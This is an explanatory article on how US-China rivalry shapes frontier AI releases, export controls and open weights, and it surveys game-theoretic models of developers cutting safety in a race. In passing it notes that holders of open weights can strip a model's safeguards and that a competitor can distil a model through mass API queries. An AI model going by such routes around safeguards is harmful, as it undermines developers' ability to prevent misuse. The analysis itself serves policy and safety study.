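# How rivalry between states affects the release of frontier AI models and their weights

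## What is meant by an AI race between states?

An AI race between states is a competition in which each government tries to ensure that its own country, not a rival, has the most capable artificial intelligence. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. Politicians and company executives use it to explain decisions about how fast to train new models, when to put them on sale, which foreigners may use them, and whether to publish the files that would let anyone run them. Private companies build nearly all the leading models, so rivalry between states affects a release mainly by changing what companies want to do or what the law lets them do.

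### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one in the summer of 2026. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, so that one system could keep a firm's accounts and also design a laboratory experiment about as well as people who do those jobs. Companies and forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date for it means little unless the definition is given.

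American official documents from late 2026 use a confusing term, "super intelligence" or SI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to prefer the term. A "super intelligence chip" in a US regulation is an advanced AI chip.

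A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has weights that anyone may download, though its training data and code may stay private. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude Fable 5, keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through its own service. They often do so through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests to a model running on its provider's computers. For example, a travel company that uses a closed model to answer customers' questions sends each question to the API and gets text back.

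A developer can cut off an API customer, watch for misuse and repair a fault for everyone at once, but it can't do any of this for copies of weights that other people have downloaded. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, points out that users who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards fairly easily. How much this matters depends on the release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. The marginal risk is small if, for example, ten equally capable models are already free to download.

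Export controls require a government licence before foreigners can receive goods or technology, or access to them. Governments disagree about when a model falls under such rules. The US order of June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that this meant treating access to a hosted model as an export. China's draft rules of October 2026 would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

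Most American controls on AI have targeted compute, the computing power used to train or run models, measured in operations or chips. A ban on shipping chips to China leaves a gap, because a Chinese laboratory can rent American processors in a Thai data centre without any chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China.

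Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Laboratories routinely use their own large models to train smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. McGuire describes it as sending the target hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and training on the answers, which reproduces a significant part, but not all, of the training process. This requires only an API account, so a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights are perfectly secure.

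### Three competitions under one name

People use "the AI race" to mean at least three different contests. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, both within and between countries. OpenAI's nearest competitors, for example, are Anthropic and Google, which are also American. Armed forces compete over AI in weapons, such as drones that select their own targets. And states compete to have the most capable general AI, because they expect it to bring economic and military power.

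The US and Chinese governments treat the military contest as separable from the general one. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said in the same interview that competition for AI supremacy would not affect that agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Two months earlier, a summit in Washington had produced a plan for a channel to handle AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As reported,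 none of these steps limits how capable a model either country may build.

The commercial contest is much harder to separate from the one between states. The firms competing for customers also make the models that governments count as national assets, so one product launch can be part of both contests. There is also disagreement about what a state would have to lead in. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that Washington is racing to the frontier and missing a second race, for adoption, in which African developers choose the models they can afford and get access to. On that view, a country could have the best model and still lose ground to a rival whose models are more widely used.

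### The main actors and events

The central body in Washington is the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issues and enforces export controls, although according to the bureau's own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule. The department also includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), have published joint assessments, including one of Kimi K3's usefulness for cyberattacks. China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology are jointly revising the catalogue of technologies whose export the country bans or restricts. The leading American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese names that recur are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which makes the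 Qwen models.

- **July 2017:** China publishes a national AI plan that aims at world leadership by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek publishes the weights of its reasoning model R1.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department requires licences for foreigners' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disables both worldwide.
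- **16 July 2026:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3; the weights follow on 27 July.
- **26 September 2026:** After the Washington summit, both governments announce the channel for AI incidents.
- **16 October 2026:** China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies.
- **19 November 2026:** The American rule on remote access to chips takes effect. Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

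An arms race is a competition between states for superior armed forces, in which each side responds to the other's additions with its own. Britain and Germany competed this way in building battleships before the First World War. Neither could end the race by reaching a particular fleet size, because each cared about its position relative to the other.

International-relations scholars often explain such races by the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines this as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so even a state that is content with what it has must prepare for a neighbour that may not be, and its preparations give the neighbour cause to prepare too. For example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any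 navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. The British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges this half correct, since Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British tended to overlook how vulnerable German trade and colonies were to the British navy.

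Two simple games show how the trap works. In each, two players separately choose whether to hold back or arm, and the table ranks the outcomes for either player from best (1) to worst (4).

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| I arm, the other holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| I hold back, the other arms | 4 | 4 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, arming is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, both players would rather hold back together, but they may still arm because neither is sure the other will hold back. Voicing this doubt makes it worse, since a player who hears that the other distrusts him has more reason to expect the other to arm. In the AI debate, "race dynamics" refers to this process, in which each side speeds up or accepts more risk because it fears the other will get there first.

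Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, the outcome in the bottom row of the table, where a state holds back while its rival arms, drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that could survive that outcome can wait and see what its rival does. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on whether the United States could survive it. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while advocates thought that if the Soviets were first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

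It is also easy to overlook the case in which neither state races. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered three cases (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build) and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the case in which neither does. People who argue for faster AI development because "they will build it anyway" make the same omission. They may be right about the rival, but they have assumed that joint restraint is impossible.

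Current AI policy resembles a security dilemma in at least one respect, because the American and Chinese governments both describe their restrictions as protective. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its chip rule stops others from exploiting American technology in ways that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), said its draft controls target no particular country and guard against misuse such as AI-written malicious code. There are also signs that China is responding in kind. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips its companies may buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own chips, though this is one American official's interpretation of Chinese motives.

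A rival explanation to this model is that some states arm because they want to dominate. Restraint does not reassure such a state and may invite an attack. Americans who see China this way, and Chinese who see the United States this way, will see the same events as a reason to go faster.

Unlike the battleships in the naval race between Britain and Germany, a frontier AI model is a commercial product that earns its developer money only if people use it. Some of those people may be in the rival country or may pass on what they learn. The question of release is therefore central to AI, though it hardly arises for warships.

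### How rivalry is supposed to affect releases

The argument that international competition dictates how companies release their models is seldom set out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs:

1. A rival is close, so the lead (the time by which one side reaches a given capability before the other) is short.
2. The prize is decisive: whoever comes second suffers a loss that is very hard to make good.
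3. So we must build faster.
4. So we must release sooner, or else withhold our models from the rival.
5. So we must publish weights to win users around the world, or else keep them secret.

The first two steps are independent claims of fact. Two countries can be weeks apart even if finishing second would do little harm. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes Chinese advances as putting American policy under pressure, and McGuire estimated in July 2026 that China was six to eight months behind. Such evidence helps establish whether the rival is close, but not how much harm finishing second would do, which is what the two camps disagreed about over the hydrogen bomb.

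Either claim can influence decisions even if it is false. Jervis notes that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel. In the late 1950s, belief in a "missile gap" favouring the Soviet Union helped drive American spending, although the United States was ahead. A mistaken belief about a Chinese laboratory could similarly lead an American one to work faster.

In the last two steps, rivalry can support opposite choices. Releasing a model early brings in users and revenue, while withholding it keeps the rival from using or distilling it. Publishing weights can win over developers abroad, and Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Keeping weights secret, however, protects any existing lead. A government or company can therefore cite the same rivalry to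 support almost any decision about a model, so citing it is weak evidence that the rivalry caused the decision.

Better evidence would be a case where someone acted against their ordinary commercial interest, or at a time that only competition with a foreign rival can explain. Government orders are easier to judge, since a company does not normally choose to switch off its best product for every customer. Launch dates are harder to judge because OpenAI would want to release its models before Anthropic even if China had no AI industry.

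## Are the United States and China racing to build AGI?

The case for racing assumes that China is trying to build AGI before the United States does. Companies in both countries say they are trying to build AGI. The two governments have been much vaguer, and most of what Beijing has published is about using AI across the economy. Whether this is a race depends on how much weight one gives to official plans, compared with what Chinese companies are doing and what their government could decide later.

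### What the US government wants

The Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. In its epigraph, Trump states that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* counts only three substantive references to China in the plan, although the whole document rests on the idea of a race. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

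The prize in this version of the race is mostly commercial. The government's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* says the United States should win because whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. A country could do that by selling chips and software to everyone else, even if nobody built AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

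Later orders haven't made AGI a national goal either. In November 2025 Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but the mission's task is to apply AI to scientific research. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order telling agencies to call AI "super intelligence", but the change of name is little evidence of what they are trying to build. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

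The Biden administration came closer to an AGI race. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in the administration's policy circles after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. People often cite this recommendation as if it were policy.

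American chip policy also fits badly with a race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government that expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware to build one. The sales make more sense if the aim is to keep the world, including China, dependent on American products, which is roughly how Sacks defends them.

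The leading American companies are openly trying to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. So the strongest version of the claim that the two countries are racing comes mainly from companies that would be building AGI anyway.

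### What China's plans contain

China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, China was to draw level with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields of AI by 2025 and become the "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about €130 billion at the time). These ambitious targets are for developing an industry, not for building AGI.

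In August 2025 the State Council followed with the "AI Plus" programme, which focuses on adoption. It set a target for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the programme.

AGI seems to appear in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026. A forum post called *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates the relevant clause as committing China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The clause is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. It is also ambiguous, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI in the Silicon Valley sense or "general-purpose AI", a system useful for many different jobs.

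The translation affects how new the clause looks. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the forum post replies that the same phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another participant thinks the five-year plan matters more than those plans because its priorities usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial leaders, which gives those leaders a reason to fund them. If that is right, provincial budgets over the next few years will be better evidence than the plan's wording.

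Readers of the plan disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan "remarkably subdued" on AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses its pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Both can be right, since a government can want to lead the AI industry without betting on AGI.

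### What Chinese founders say they are building

Chinese founders speak much less cautiously about AGI than their government does. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Zhang Peng of Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have said the same of their companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective in AI. That September, he called AGI only a step towards artificial superintelligence.

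Transformer discounts these ambitions because the money behind them is small. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised, including its stock market listing, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a favorable example for that argument, since Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is a large sum, though still well below what the largest American companies spend.

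Chinese researchers also disagree with the Americans, and with each other, about what AGI would be. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think true AGI must be embodied, meaning able to act in the physical world. A laboratory with that goal would put more effort into robots and might not consider a better chatbot to be AGI.

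### The "different race" view and the evidence against it

Many China specialists conclude that Beijing is racing to adopt AI, and that Washington has mistaken this for a race to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that there is no sign of a Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI at scale would need to. The lack of such an effort is better evidence than the wording of plans, because the effort would be expensive and hard to hide.

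The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees. From policy documents and industry behaviour, it concludes that Beijing is not choosing between adoption and AGI but "fusing them" into one state-directed project, and that official use of the word "frontier" has covered AGI models since the 2017 plan. The second claim runs into the translation problem again. The first is harder to dismiss, because a company that sells AI to factories earns money and collects data that it can use to train better models. Other evidence also suggests that Beijing is pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, as well as reports that the authorities told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that they consider the work strategically sensitive.

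Both sides may also be mistaking a constraint on China for a preference. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that adoption suits China's advantages, such as its industrial base and plentiful sector-specific data. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. If the chip shortage explains the strategy, Beijing could move closer to the American approach once it had enough chips. But if the strategy reflects what the leadership wants from AI, more chips would mostly mean more adoption. The published plans are consistent with either explanation.

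### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*, makes the fullest case against the claim that the United States and China are racing to build AGI. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the supposed US-China race began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. Almost all the people promoting the strong version of the claim are in the West, he writes, and many of them stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

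He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true through the security dilemma. Chinese officials who see the United States racing may decide that they have to race too. He also worries about countries disagreeing on the stakes, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had had vastly different ideas of how destructive the weapons were. Similarly, an official who expects superintelligence and one who expects better software could misread each other's moves.

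Rendall and colleagues largely accept this account, and add that neither country had shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The export controls that both governments announced in 2026 have weakened that part of the evidence. Transformer's article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings.

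There is plenty of evidence that American companies and politicians cite competition with China to win policy arguments. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times in support of requests that include looser copyright rules for training data. According to Lawfare, Senator Ted Cruz argued in Congress that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules.

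Evidence that this rhetoric changes decisions is thinner. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed it, but his main stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to show randomly chosen people the same proposal with and without a mention of China, and compare support. Testimony from lobbyists and policy experts is no substitute, since they see only the campaigns they work on or follow.

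Sacks heard a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai say that the Action Plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh describes, but the evidence is a single remark. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient regulation may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. China could have adopted lenient rules in response to American pressure, or it might have chosen them anyway to help its economy grow.

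### Intentions, capabilities and the missile gap

The usual reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognize the importance of AGI. If it did, it could already draw on DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies. On this view, the contents of the five-year plan hardly matter, and a prudent American government should plan for what China could do, because it might not be able to correct a mistake about China's intentions in time.

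This argument is reasonable, but planning against capabilities can also go wrong. The best-known example is the "missile gap" of about 1957 to 1961. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to forecast how many ICBMs it would have.

| Date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 estimate | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
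| August 1958 estimate | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 estimate | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number, autumn 1961 | About 4 |

The analysts of August 1958 were estimating what Soviet industry could build, and they may not have been far wrong. But the first Soviet ICBM was clumsy and slow to fuel, and Moscow chose to deploy only a few and wait for better designs. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Satellite photographs showed the following year that it did not exist, and by then the United States had several dozen ICBMs. It later deployed about a thousand. The Soviet Union then built up its force and overtook the United States around 1970, becoming the rival that American planners had feared. Historians dispute how far the American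 build-up caused the Soviet one.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could inspect its missiles in 1958, whereas anyone can test a Chinese model that is on sale or download one with open weights. The present disagreement is mostly about what Beijing wants, which satellite images cannot show, although they can show very large data centres. Khrushchev exaggerated his strength, while China's published plans, if misleading, may understate its interest in AGI. The consequences of a mistake could also differ. The United States could have fallen behind in missiles for a few years and then caught up, but if AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, a country that underestimated its rival might fall further behind even while trying to catch up.

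## How could a race make each side accept more risk?

A developer with a rival may take risks that it would refuse without one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the atomic bomb as an example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists went on worrying until the first test in July 1945, which they carried out anyway. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, though Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

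Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this kind of choice. The models are useful for working out what one has to assume to conclude that a race is dangerous, and what would make it less dangerous. Nobody can measure most of the quantities in them, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous the AI race is.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Many later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI:

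1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins by building its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. With probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely.

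The number *e* measures the "enmity" between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *Δ*, which here is a difference in capability and not a length of time. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. It has two options:

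- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team values that result at 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Overtake.** Its own AI then works with a probability just under *s* − *Δ*, which is also its expected payoff.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *Δ*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep its lead with a safety level as high as *Δ*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would cut its own precautions and win. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the leading team in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

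With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

In this model, the leader's safety depends only on the ratio of its lead to the enmity between the sides, so halving the enmity makes the leader exactly as safe as doubling the lead. American policy has concentrated on the lead, but making defeat less frightening for the other side would work just as well in the model.

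The average risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other. The next table uses the paper's formulas, with capabilities between 0 and 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
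| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With capabilities between 0 and 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Once they know everyone's, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Putting an AI system on sale shows rivals roughly how capable its developer is, so in the model a release could raise the risk of disaster even if the released product were harmless. But the model leaves out the drawbacks of ignorance. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make both sides more secretive and to make it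 harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

The high risks in the first table depend on some strong assumptions: cutting safety always increases speed at a fixed rate, the team with the highest score always wins, and each team chooses its safety level once and can't wait to see whether the technology becomes safer.

### Leaders, laggards and uncertainty

Armstrong and colleagues find that a longer lead is always safer if everyone can see it. Stafford and colleagues find that this may not hold when states can wait and learn. In their model, two states advance through three levels of knowledge at unpredictable times. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and which version to use. The most powerful version a state can build has the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of causing a disaster. A state that reaches the top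 level can deploy safely.

In one of their examples, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it waited until it knew more, it could get the same performance at a risk of 1%. A laggard that is desperate not to lose may not wait. The overall risk can therefore be higher when one state is behind than when the two are level, if enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a decent chance of winning. Otherwise the laggard holds back, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. So even if we knew the exact size of the American lead, we could not predict from that alone how much risk a lagging China would take.

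The other main result is that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. With enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk per attempt is below about 17%. If it is above about 20%, they wait, and even when neither is ahead they deploy only a weaker version. An engineering advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer, but it would also tempt both states to deploy their most powerful versions. Once the risk is below about 17%, further safety improvements do reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying those versions.

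These results hold only if each state sees the other's progress and prefers defeat to a shared disaster, and if waiting makes the technology safer. Where several outcomes would be stable, Stafford and colleagues study the least dangerous one, so real states could end up with a more dangerous one.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) looks more closely at what states know. A state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to keep up, as in the missile gap. Accurate information can correct this, and a state that learns it is far behind may give up. But two states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than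 private information unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible and helps explain why they are so pessimistic about information.

### Models of the US-China race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, ask when the United States and China would both choose to accelerate. In their model, the first country to build AGI gets a benefit *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability *x*, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

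A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less, they are in a coordination game much like the Stag Hunt. For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating against a careful rival then gains a country 1.6. If the loss from the added danger, *c*, is 1, both accelerate and get 5 each, though they would get 6 each if both held back. If *c* is 3, each would accelerate only if the other did.

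This last result assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful country builds AGI first. The second country therefore adds no danger by joining in. If two reckless programmes were more dangerous than one, a country would have more reason to hold back even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their conclusions.

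Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that even the worst disaster would not deter a race already under way. Let *V* be the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- **Deploy first:** *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
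- **Come second:** −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term appears in both lines and cancels out, so a country prefers to deploy first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. Suppose *π* is 0.5, *I* is 1 and *D* is 10. A country will deploy if AGI is worth more than 2, although it can expect a net benefit only if AGI is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102.

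The cancellation happens only because Tan assumes that if a country waits, its rival will still deploy just as soon and no more safely. If neither deployed, waiting would have a payoff of 0 and the threshold would be 12 again. Abraham and colleagues can find room for cooperation because the countries in their analysis choose before the race starts. So the dispute is largely about whether the rival will build AGI regardless, which Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts China will do.

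Tan also considers a country that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. This belief adds *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>) to the benefit of going first, where *D* is the harm from a disaster and *π* is the chance the country gives each AI of being safe. If the harm is 100 and the country thinks its own AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, the extra benefit is 10. The people most worried about a disaster may therefore be the most eager to race, if they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan sees this reasoning in the public arguments of Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. But sharing the prize weakens the motive to race, and if the country in second place received nearly half the value, there would be little reason to hurry.

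Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. Their two states choose between pausing the development of superintelligence, which removes the danger, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, how uncertain the technology is and how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing. There are four possible situations:

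- **Both pause**, because the possible catastrophe outweighs anything they could win.
- **Both race**, because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Either could happen**, depending on whether they trust each other.
- **The leader pauses and the laggard races**, because the leader is likely to win anyway and the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

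The last of these shows why an average estimate of the danger isn't enough to predict what two unequal states will do. Roussel and colleagues argue that joint restraint is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence is open letters and American opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how China's leaders see the risk. Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence.

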